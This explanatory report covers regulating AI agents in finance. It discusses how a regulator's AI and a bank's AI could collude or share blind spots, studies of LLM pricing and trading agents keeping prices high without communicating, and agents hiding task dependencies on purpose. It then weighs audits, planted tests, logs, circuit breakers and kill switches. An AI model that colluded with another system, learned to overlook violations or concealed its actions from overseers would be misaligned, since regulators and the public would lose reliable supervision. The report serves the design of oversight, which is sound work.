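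Paying this much would prevent bribes, but ten disclosures a year would cost the authority £40 million, even if most of the supervisors would have told the truth without being paid. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies an authority that can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so has to reward both. Tolerating some collusion can then be the better choice, although it weakens deterrence.

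The authority can also reduce S. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress should make silence less valuable to the firm, even if this weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs. Heavier fines raise S. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, show that punishing a manager more harshly raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. The £20 million fine in the inspection model helped deter false reports, but once a supervisor has found one, escaping the fine is worth £20 million to a lender that can pay it. On the same terms as before, the reward would have to be £16 million. An authority that raises its fines should therefore also watch its supervisors more closely.

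In all these cases the supervisor finds something and hides it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a deal made before the supervisor investigates, in which it accepts a payment not to look. For a supervising AI, this might mean never opening certain files. An auditor who reviewed only the AI's findings would not detect this, because the AI would have no finding to hide.

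### What an AI supervisor could gain

Neither a fine nor a £4 million reward matters to a program, but bribery is still possible. The people who supply the authority's AI can gain if it doesn't report the firm. The AI can also gain, in a limited sense, if its developers train it on a score that the firm can influence.

Collusion through the supplier is the easier case. Suppose the authority hires a vendor, as Danielsson and Uthemann suggest, and the vendor earns £3 million a year from the authority and £60 million from banks. Its managers have little reason to make the authority's AI very good at catching the banks, their best customers. The banks could reward the vendor by renewing their contracts, and doing so openly may even help. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that when a firm publicly hires a lenient official, other officials learn that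 leniency is rewarded, which they would not learn from a secret bribe. The firm can also defend the hire in court on grounds of skill, much as a bank could defend a software contract.

A training score can also work like a payment. An authority might score its AI on the share of queries that banks answer on time. If one bank's agent answers narrow questions within two seconds but passes broad ones to a lawyer, who takes a week, the AI scores better by asking narrow questions. If developers keep training it on these scores, it will probably ask fewer broad questions and miss the bank's problems. The bank's agent has in effect rewarded it with quick answers for asking narrow questions. Laffont and Tirole describe a human version, in which the industry refrains from criticising an agency that values a quiet life.

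This example shows the most plausible route to collusion, because neither AI has to understand that it has made a deal and nobody has to intend one. The authority could largely prevent this kind of collusion by choosing a better score.

A deliberate deal would be harder to sustain. Since no court will enforce it, the two sides keep to it mainly because they expect to meet again. Tirole therefore thinks organisations may want to keep such relationships short. A human inspector might visit a bank a few times a year, but an AI that sends one query a minute deals with the bank 1,440 times a day. Each side would have many chances to reward the other for cooperating or retaliate if the other stopped.

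An AI can repay a favour from an earlier exchange only if it carries something over, such as notes or the effects of further training. Copies of the same model might be able to collude with less memory, because each tends to respond as the other would. In some experiments, language models have also judged the work of similar models too generously.

### When both systems miss the same violation

Shared models cause a simpler problem. Suppose the bank's runtime check misses 5% of violations and so does the authority's AI. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25% of violations (5% of 5%). If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

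p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each system's miss rate. With 10,000 violations, the results are:

| Correlation between mistakes | Share both systems miss | Violations missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | about 260 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

If the two systems' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than ten times as many violations get past both systems as the authority would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If the correlation is 1, the second system catches no violations that the first one misses. Both can happen without any agreement between the systems.

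The 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the figure for a real bank and its regulator. Correlation could come from the same underlying model, overlapping training data or a shared supplier of market data. An attacker can make the correlation worse. Kurshan and colleagues warn that finance's dependence on a few vendors' models exposes firms' and regulators' models alike. A hidden instruction that works on the bank's model may well work on the regulator's copy.

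An authority could measure the correlation between the two systems' errors by giving both the same 4,000 planted violations. With 200 misses each, they would share about 10 if their errors were independent and about 105 if the correlation were 0.5. The test can also help distinguish a blind spot from collusion. If the authority's AI misses a violation even when it works alone, it probably has a blind spot. If it reports the violation alone but drops it after exchanging messages with the bank's AI, something in the exchange changed the result. The messages may contain a good explanation, a planted instruction or some kind of bargain, so a person should read them.

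### Learning algorithms that keep prices high

The experimental evidence on collusion between AI systems comes mostly from simulated markets. The best-known early study, by Calvano and co-authors (2020), used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each action will earn in each situation and updates those estimates by trial and error. Two such programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that they learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both raised their prices again.

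Lee's figures show why punishment deters price cuts. The market has four sellers, each with a cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price is 1.33, and a monopolist who owned all four would charge 2.05. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others retaliate and everyone falls back to competitive pricing, it earns only 0.08 a round, which is 0.12 less than at the monopoly price. Two rounds of retaliation therefore more than cancel the gain from the price cut.

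Language models need much less practice than Q-learning algorithms to reach prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and co-authors (2026) gave GPT-4 agents a cost, a price ceiling, the recent history of prices and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not send messages, but each could leave itself notes for the next round. Fish and co-authors ran 21 two-seller markets for 300 rounds under each of two prompts. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and were higher with the one that warned against undermining profitability.

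Fish and co-authors also tested whether the notes affected prices. They returned finished simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed the simulations from there. Prices rose significantly, so the agents' concern about retaliation helped cause the high prices.

When Garra repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was weaker. Under the first prompt, 76% of markets ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, 29% ended above the competitive price.

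Lee asked whether sellers still collude when their models come from different companies. He used small, cheap models from four providers, set to minimum reasoning, and ran each combination he tested 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Sellers using Gemini captured 72%, those using DeepSeek 24%, and those using GPT none, as their prices drifted so high that customers left. As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model markets. Only the market where each seller used a different company's model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

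Other differences between sellers matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents based on DeepSeek-R1 set prices under varying conditions:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
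| One language model, one Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Making one model smaller did little to disrupt the pattern, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Using a different kind of algorithm disrupted it much more. Adding more sellers eventually helped too, although three agents reached higher prices than two.

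How the agents are deployed also affects the result. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Conventional learning programs ended up with competitive prices in 25 of 28 pairings after ten million rounds. Language models that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. When they instead saw summaries of past results and changed their pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds, prices between similar agents fell towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine how a firm deploys an agent as well as the agent's model and prompt.

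Trading programs have also learned to collude in simulations. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated several Q-learning traders that all knew an asset's true value. Such traders earn more as a group if each trades cautiously, because heavy trading reveals what they know. In markets with little random trading and inefficient prices, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish large price movements with a burst of aggressive trading.

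In noisier markets they also earned collusive profits, but without any punishment. An aggressive strategy sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. The program then stops using it, so it never gets the results that would correct its low estimate. A strategy that does well by luck stays in use, so later results correct the program's high estimate. Over time the programs drop aggressive strategies and keep cautious ones, which raises profits for all of them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". They gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings, which they consider helpful to collusion but not strictly necessary.

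### Why rivals are only indirect evidence

None of these experiments included a supervisor. Two sellers both earn more when prices are high, so each has a reason to keep them high once it can predict the other's response. The authority's AI and the bank's AI have opposed tasks, and the authority's AI gains nothing by staying silent unless its score or its vendor's contracts reward silence. The researchers also told their pricing agents to maximise profit, and an authority is unlikely to give its AI a goal that it shares with the bank.

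The experiments suggest that AI systems can collude without talking to each other. The agents in Lee's market could only post prices, and many still kept them high. A regulator's AI and a firm's AI could likewise collude without ever making a secret agreement that an official could find in their messages.

The traders' artificial stupidity may be the closest parallel to what could happen in supervision. Suppose the authority's AI learns from whether its alerts lead to confirmed cases. It raises three alerts about one bank's overseas payments, and by chance all three have innocent explanations. If it then stops checking those payments, it will never discover that the next 20 were criminal. The bank would benefit from this learned blind spot without having offered or agreed to anything. The authority could prevent this by making the AI check a few payments of every kind, even where its past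 alerts led to no confirmed cases.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one model a set of accounts with planted violations and ask a second model to find them. They would then compare what the second model reports when it works alone with what it reports after 1,000 exchanges with the first. They could repeat the comparison while varying how the models are scored, what they remember and which models are paired.

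### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tell the AI not to collude. Garra tried a warning of this kind on pricing agents, and it reduced high prices without eliminating them. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. Adding another active seller to the market worked best. An authority should likewise rely less on instructing its AI than on how it scores the AI and pays the vendor. It could score the AI on the planted violations it reports, and pay the vendor partly on the same basis. However, the vendor may then tune its product to the kinds of violation that the authority tends to plant.

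**Using different vendors** does more to reduce shared blind spots than to prevent collusion. An authority can accept a noticeably worse model if it makes different mistakes. If the bank's check misses 5% of violations and the authority's AI misses 10%, but their mistakes have a correlation of only 0.1, both miss about 1.2% of violations. That is less than half the 2.6% that two models would both miss if each missed 5% and their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. Lee's results give less reason to expect that changing vendors would stop two systems from coordinating. Vendors may also build on the same underlying model, so the authority has to ask which model each product uses. Barring the authority's vendor from selling to banks would remove the conflict of interest, but few leading vendors would accept those terms.

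**A second supervisor** makes silence more expensive. Suppose the bank that would pay £5 million for silence faces two supervisors with the same evidence, and the authority offers £2 million to whichever discloses first. The bank must then give each supervisor at least £2 million, which costs it £5 million in total and leaves no gain. With one supervisor, the authority would have to offer £4 million.

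For AI systems, the rewards would go to two competing vendors. The arrangement works only if the second system has the evidence itself and doesn't just read the first one's summary. Using two systems also adds false alarms. If each system wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 innocent cases and their errors are independent, the authority gets about 199 false alarms instead of 100. It also leaves open who supervises the second supervisor. Kofman and Lawarrée distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing extra but may collude, from external ones, who cost more but don't. An outside system that the authority uses only occasionally would be a reasonable compromise.

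**Random human audits** are more likely to detect continuing collusion than a single concealed case. Suppose the regulator's AI closes 10,000 cases a month without a finding, and 20 of them hide a violation. Officials reopen a random 2% of the closed cases and always recognise a concealed violation. They have about a 33% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 91% chance within six months. At two hours a case, the audits would occupy about three officials full time. Officials must keep their upcoming selections hidden from the AI, and they need the original records because the AI could have left the violation out of its summary.

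**Planted test cases** cost less. To detect an agreement not to look, the authority should put some of the violations in files that its AI has no particular reason to open. To detect a deal, the authority needs the bank's AI to take part in the exchange as usual. As with the test invoices described earlier, senior staff at the bank would have to know about the cases, but neither AI should be able to recognise them.

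**A limited message vocabulary** makes explicit bargaining difficult. At one message a minute, the four-bit reason codes described earlier would still carry 5,760 bits a day, enough for about 700 characters of ordinary text if the sender can choose the codes freely. The sender could convey much less if software checks each code against the facts. No vocabulary would prevent the two systems from coordinating through actions, such as answering some questions faster than others. The authority would also lose explanations that don't fit a code.

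Limiting what the AI knows about the firm may be more useful. The authority could remove the bank's name and start each case without memory of earlier ones, as academic journals hide an author's name from reviewers. Tirole cites anonymous review as a way to limit a relationship to a single encounter. A large bank would probably be recognisable from its accounts anyway. The AI would also have no record of any promises the bank had broken, so officials would have to consider that history at a later stage.

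**A log held by a third party** protects the record from tampering by either side. The authority's AI should not control the only copy, since it is one of the systems under suspicion. A national audit office could store the encrypted log while a separate team held the key, which would limit the damage if the log were stolen. Besides messages, the log should show which files the AI opened and which alerts it drafted but did not send, because an agreement not to investigate leaves no trace in the messages.

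With such a log, an auditor could use the method Fish and co-authors applied to pricing agents. The auditor would restore the authority's AI to its state before an exchange, remove the bank's comment and run the case again. If the AI raises an alert in 45 of 50 runs without the comment and in only 5 of 50 with it, the comment caused the drop in alerts. A person can then judge whether the comment was a good explanation. The authority would have to keep old versions of the model and its notes, and its vendor would have to agree to preserve them.

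Finally, the authority can make the AI's silence worth less to the bank. If officials also receive the payment operator's data and would find the violation themselves 60% of the time, silence is worth £2 million to the bank instead of £5 million, and a reward of £1.6 million is enough. Tirole predicts that organisations will go further and replace a supervisor's discretion with fixed rules, such as an automatic referral to officials whenever an agent pays one invoice twice. Under such a rule, the AI can't offer to stay silent in exchange for a bribe, but supervision loses the discretion that GovAI values.

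## Whether the regulator's AI should be able to stop an action

An automatic referral to officials leaves the bank's agent running until one of them reads it. The authority's AI could act sooner if it had powers of its own, which could range from flagging a payment to closing a market.

### Six powers, from a flag to a market halt

| Power | Example | How reversible is it? | Who would probably be liable for a mistake? |
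|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The AI marks a payment as suspicious | Fully, unless the flag leaks | Nobody |
| Demand an explanation | The bank must say why its agent changed an account | The bank doesn't get its staff time back | Nobody, and the bank bears its own costs |
| Delay | A payment waits ten minutes | Mostly, but a missed deadline stays missed | The bank, for charges the customer incurs |
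| Cap | The agent can pay at most £5,000 at a time | The cap lifts at once, but lost business may not return | Usually nobody |
| Suspend one agent | The agent makes no payments | The agent can restart, but someone may have to repair half-finished tasks | The bank, if it had no backup plan |
| Halt a market | All trading stops | Trading can reopen, but nobody gets back the trades they missed | Usually nobody, so investors bear the loss |

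The last column is a rough guide, since liability depends on the country and the contract. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the FCA from damages claims over how it does its job, unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights. US courts generally give similar protection to exchanges acting as regulators. So the authority that sets the detector's threshold seldom pays for false alarms, and has too little reason to avoid them.

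The clearest existing rule covers delaying payments. Since October 2024, UK banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours, but they must cover any interest or charges this causes the customer. If the regulator used a more severe power, such as suspending a bank's AI agent, the bank would probably argue that it was only obeying the regulator. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen it and what precautions they took. A bank that knows the regulator can suspend its agent can foresee a suspension, so it should have another way to pay its customers' bills.

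### Ten thousand alarms a day

Suppose firms' agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The authority's detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Although the detector is very accurate, only about 1% of its alarms are right. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so wrongly flagging just one in 1,000 harmless actions produces far more false alarms than real ones. To make half the alarms right, the authority would have to cut that rate to about one in 100,000.

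If every alarm automatically stops something, the authority makes about 101 wrongful stops for each correct one. An automatic stop is therefore worthwhile only if a correct one prevents at least 101 times as much harm as a wrongful one causes. With some invented costs, the threshold varies enormously:

| Response to one alarm | Cost of a wrongful stop | Harm a correct stop must prevent |
|---|---|---|
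| Hold the payment for ten minutes | £0.05 | £5 |
| Hold the payment until the next day | £5 | £505 |
| Suspend the agent for four hours | £1,200 | about £121,000 |

A ten-minute hold on a suspicious £4,900 invoice easily passes this test, but suspending the whole agent because of that invoice doesn't.

Suspension looks even worse when the alarms are counted by agent. Suppose the 10 million actions come from 10,000 agents, each taking 1,000 a day. A healthy agent triggers one false alarm a day on average, and about 63% of healthy agents trigger at least one. If a single alarm led to suspension, the authority would suspend about 6,300 healthy agents every day.

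The regulator's AI could instead hold each flagged action briefly and suspend an agent only after ten alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, they would suspend a healthy agent about once every two and a half years. A faulty agent responsible for all 100 harmful actions would reach the limit after about ten of them, and the holds would have caught nearly all of those. However, a healthy agent could be suspended if false alarms come in clusters, for instance when a toy shop's agent suddenly pays many new suppliers in December. And if the 100 harmful actions come from 100 different agents, none would reach the limit.

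Having people review every alarm would require a large staff. At five minutes each, 10,099 alarms a day would take about 840 hours to review, or 120 people reviewing for seven hours each. To finish each review within a ten-minute hold, the authority would need at least 35 reviewers on duty day and night. With fewer, many holds would expire before anyone had looked at the payment, and the outcome would depend on whether the system releases or cancels payments by default.

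A second automated test could make the work manageable. If it kept 95% of the correct alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, officials would receive about 194 alarms a day, nearly half of them correct, and three people could review them. However, together the two tests would miss six harmful actions a day instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same underlying model. Alternatively, the bank could ask each customer to confirm the payment, which would spread 10,000 quick questions among thousands of people who know whether they meant to pay.

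### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Exchanges have long let software stop trading, so they have the most experience with automatic stops. On 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, gives the official account of the trading pause that day.

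One of the markets that fell was for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract that tracks the main US share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Between 2:30 and 2:45 p.m., sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. Berman (2010), an SEC official, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that waiting buy orders had fallen from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000.

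At 2:45:28, CME's software detected that the latest price was about to trigger a series of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Those sales would have pushed the price outside a range of six points in either direction. The software paused trading for five seconds, and the price rebounded afterwards.

The regulators concluded in their final report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. CME did not need to find or stop the seller. A fund manager's algorithm that had been selling heavily before the pause kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

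This is encouraging, but it is one event, and nobody can know how the price would have moved without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a joint advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

The pause also didn't protect individual shares. While the futures were recovering, hundreds of shares and exchange-traded funds fell to absurd prices, some to a penny or less. Procter & Gamble was down 36% at its lowest point. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways. As these firms withdrew, the remaining sellers found few buyers.

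The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The preliminary report did not determine whether this sent sell orders to markets with fewer buyers or gave buyers time to arrive. The traders whom Berman and his colleagues later interviewed said the slowdown had not stopped them trading. They said they had withdrawn mainly because prices were moving too fast for them to trust their data.

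### Whether circuit breakers calm trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming sell early because they fear being unable to sell later.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and his co-authors found evidence for this, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. They modelled the same market with and without a circuit breaker, then compared the model's predictions with E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose and sharp falls became more likely. The data fit the model, but they are weaker evidence that the circuit breaker caused these changes, because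 bad news can both bring a market closer to the threshold and make it more volatile.

China's experience is a warning against tight thresholds. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that tripped at 5%. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it. Chen recommends wider limits in more volatile markets, and triggers that respond to signs of a malfunctioning market as well as to falling prices.

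The US breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The group consisted of exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, with advisers from trading and investment firms. It had no similar market without halts for comparison. Chen saw no obvious signs of malfunction before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them.

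The WFE, the global trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before those halts, which contradicts the magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but that more buyers came in for the shares that had fallen most.

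The best evidence on what happens after a pause comes from individual shares in Tokyo, where the exchange set the trigger in yen rather than as a percentage. A band of ¥30, for example, is 3% of a ¥1,000 share but 2% of a ¥1,500 share, so the same percentage move can pause one and not the other. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used this difference to study seven years of orders for the 500 largest firms and found that pauses reduced later volatility. The benefit was weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a regulator would most want it.

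An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found the opposite: volatility was higher after pauses. It compared trading before and after Nasdaq introduced the rule, so other changes between the two periods may have affected the result. Kasahara and Yamada avoid that problem, but they measure only what a pause does once it starts, so their result doesn't rule out a rush to trade beforehand.

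The pauses helped because traders could still submit orders while trading was paused, and many offered to buy what others were selling. A hold on an AI agent would have no such benefit if nobody knew about it. The authority's AI should therefore tell the bank and the customer at once, so that someone can check the payment during the hold.

Agents could also produce a magnet effect. If the authority suspends a trading agent at a loss of £1 million, an agent with access to that figure may sell faster once it has lost £900,000. An agent that pays suppliers has less incentive to speed up, unless its developers have trained it to finish every task.

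### Who holds the kill switch

EU rules already require algorithmic traders to have an emergency stop, but the firm controls it. RTS 6, the technical standard for investment firms that use trading algorithms, requires each firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind every order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest. Its compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able to contact, at any time, someone who does.

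RTS 6 also requires testing, pre-trade limits and real-time monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight Capital showed why a firm needs someone with clear instructions for responding to such an alert.

The regulator doesn't operate the firm's kill function, but it can act through the trading venue. A companion standard, RTS 7, requires venues to be able to suspend a member at the regulator's request and then cancel its waiting orders. The regulator's AI could use a similar arrangement for payments by asking the payment operator to stop accepting an agent's instructions. This would work even if the bank's own controls had failed.

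A kill function can't undo completed trades. If an algorithm has bought £50 million of shares by mistake, cancelling its remaining orders still leaves the firm owning those shares, and somebody has to decide whether to sell them and how quickly.

### What can go wrong when an agent stops

Agents often carry out tasks whose steps depend on each other, so stopping halfway can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Suppose a law firm's agent is handling a house purchase, and it has drawn down the buyer's mortgage loan and must pay the seller by 2 p.m. If the authority suspends the agent from 1:50 until 3 p.m., the agent misses the deadline. The buyer then owes interest on the mortgage without owning the house, and the seller may miss the payment on their next home.

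Stopping an AI agent can spread the damage to healthy firms, especially when several agents are stopped at once. Suppose three banks each have £10 million in cash. Bank A owes Bank B £50 million, B owes C £50 million, and C owes A £50 million. Normally they can pay in instalments, because each £10 million comes back round the circle. If the authority suspends the agent that makes A's payments, B can pay C only the £10 million it already has. C can then pay A £20 million. B still owes £40 million and C owes £30 million, although neither did anything wrong. If the three banks used the same AI model and the authority suspended all their agents after a faulty update, none of the banks would pay anything.

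Even well-rehearsed stops are hard to coordinate. In March 2020, share trading halted automatically, but CME stopped its futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, CME was about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. The group recommended compulsory annual tests for important firms. A stop that an authority hoped never to use would need regular tests at least as much.

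An attacker who seized the authority's controls could suspend agents across the country. Triggering the controls may be easier, because it doesn't require breaking into anything. Under a rule that suspends an agent after ten alarms, someone could get a rival company's agent suspended by sending the company ten odd-looking invoices, each of which would raise an alarm when the agent tried to pay it. A trader who had bet on falling prices might gain by making a large buyer's agent look faulty enough to be suspended.

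The authority could reduce this danger by ignoring alarms that outsiders can easily trigger, and by letting its AI suspend no more than, say, five agents an hour without approval from two officials. But if 50 agents really failed at once, this limit would leave 45 of them running until the officials answered.

### Shorter and narrower stops

These dangers are good reasons not to let an AI suspend whole agents freely, but they have much less force against milder powers.

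**A short hold** gives someone time to check an action without cancelling it. The authority must decide what happens when the hold expires. Releasing the payment is safer if most alarms are false and the money can be recovered, but extending the hold may be better for a large transfer abroad. The law firm's agent would need a way to report its 2 p.m. deadline so that a person could review its case first.

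**A limit set in advance** lets the bank plan. Officials choose the threshold, as they would for a triggered facility, and the bank can include it in the agent's instructions. With a £5,000 cap, for example, the agent can pass larger payments to staff before it starts a task. There is also some evidence that a limit can replace a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which traders used stop-loss orders, and found that limiting how far prices could move was about as effective as halting trade, provided the two rules used the same price range and time period. The price limit did worse when its time period was too short.

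**Pausing only the disputed step and those that depend on it** lets the agent continue the rest of its work. Suppose an importer's agent has five jobs: buy €40,000, pay a German supplier, book a lorry to collect the goods, pay wages and file a tax return. The authority's AI disputes the supplier payment because the account details have changed. It should hold that payment and the lorry booking, which depends on it, but let the wages and tax return go ahead. If the agent has already bought the euros, the importer still risks a loss on the exchange rate.

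The checkpoint inside the firm would be the natural place to do this, but it would need a record of which steps depend on which. If the agent left the lorry off that record by mistake, the lorry would still arrive for goods nobody had paid for. An agent could also hide a dependency on purpose so that a step goes ahead, so the bank should work out the important dependencies itself.

Caps and holds don't stop an agent from stealing customers' data, which can do great damage in ten minutes without a payment being made. If evidence from outside the firm shows that an agent is out of control, suspending it may be the least harmful choice. The bank should agree in advance how to bring the agent's tasks to a safe stopping point.

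### What the law allows

Circuit breakers are lawful even though no official approves each halt. Exchanges write the rule, the regulator approves it, and the software only checks whether prices have fallen by 7%. An AI that weighed the evidence and chose between a cap and a suspension would exercise discretion that the law gives to a public body. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act makes this distinction explicit by allowing a fully automated official decision only where a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement.

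UK law is less explicit but is written on the assumption that people decide. When the FCA imposes a requirement on a firm on its own initiative, the 2000 Act entitles the firm to written reasons, a chance to respond and a referral to a tribunal. The requirement can take effect immediately in urgent cases. The Act also requires the decision to involve a person who did not gather the evidence, although a sufficiently senior person can decide alone when necessary. An AI that detected a problem and ordered the stop itself would combine the jobs that this rule is meant to separate.

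In the US, the SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to 10 days. It can also close all exchanges for up to 90 days, but only if it notifies the President and the President doesn't disapprove, according to the Westlaw Journal (2020).

Written reasons are a particular problem for a language model because its explanations of its own decisions may be untrue, as Reed and colleagues also note. It would be safer for the authority to cite the evidence and the published rule, such as "eleven payments for one invoice, limit one", because the bank can check both.

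An appeal may also come too late, because a four-hour suspension would end long before a tribunal could hear the case. The bank would also have little to win, because the FCA is protected from damages. The authority could instead volunteer to compensate people for wrongful stops. At the invented costs above, compensation would come to only £500 a day for 10,000 mistaken ten-minute holds, but about £7.6 million for 6,300 mistaken suspensions, which would give the authority a strong reason to prefer holds.

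Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU gave final approval to delay them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

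Even then, Article 14 will not cover many financial agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the authority's own AI either, since the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention financial supervision. For agents it does cover, the paper warns that taking many steps without approval creates a gap in oversight, and that the Act's requirements rule out high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

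Article 14 also gives the stop button to the people overseeing the system for the firm that uses it, much as RTS 6 gives the kill function to the trading firm. The article doesn't give regulators a live control. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that because the Act relies on occasional checks, regulators lack suitable tools to oversee agents and intervene in their actions when necessary.

### The overseer who absorbs the blame

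A simple way to satisfy a law that requires human decisions is to have an official approve the AI's decision to stop an action. Critics worry that the official will have little influence but will take the blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person nearest the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology and its owners.

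The false-alarm figures show how easily this could happen. If ten officials share 10,099 alarms over a seven-hour day, each has about 25 seconds per alarm. An official who approves everything authorizes about 1,000 wrongful stops a day, while one who rejects everything is right 99% of the time but lets every harmful action through. Neither is really overseeing the AI, and an inquiry could blame either for a decision no one could make properly in 25 seconds.

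Reed and colleagues make the organisation responsible for preventing such rubber-stamping, through training and better processes. An authority would need to do more than train its officials. It would have to limit the number of alarms each official receives, show them evidence that the AI didn't write, and let them refuse a stop without having to justify every refusal. It should also record who chose the detector's threshold and the number of reviewers, because the managers who make those choices have more control over the error rate than the official on duty.
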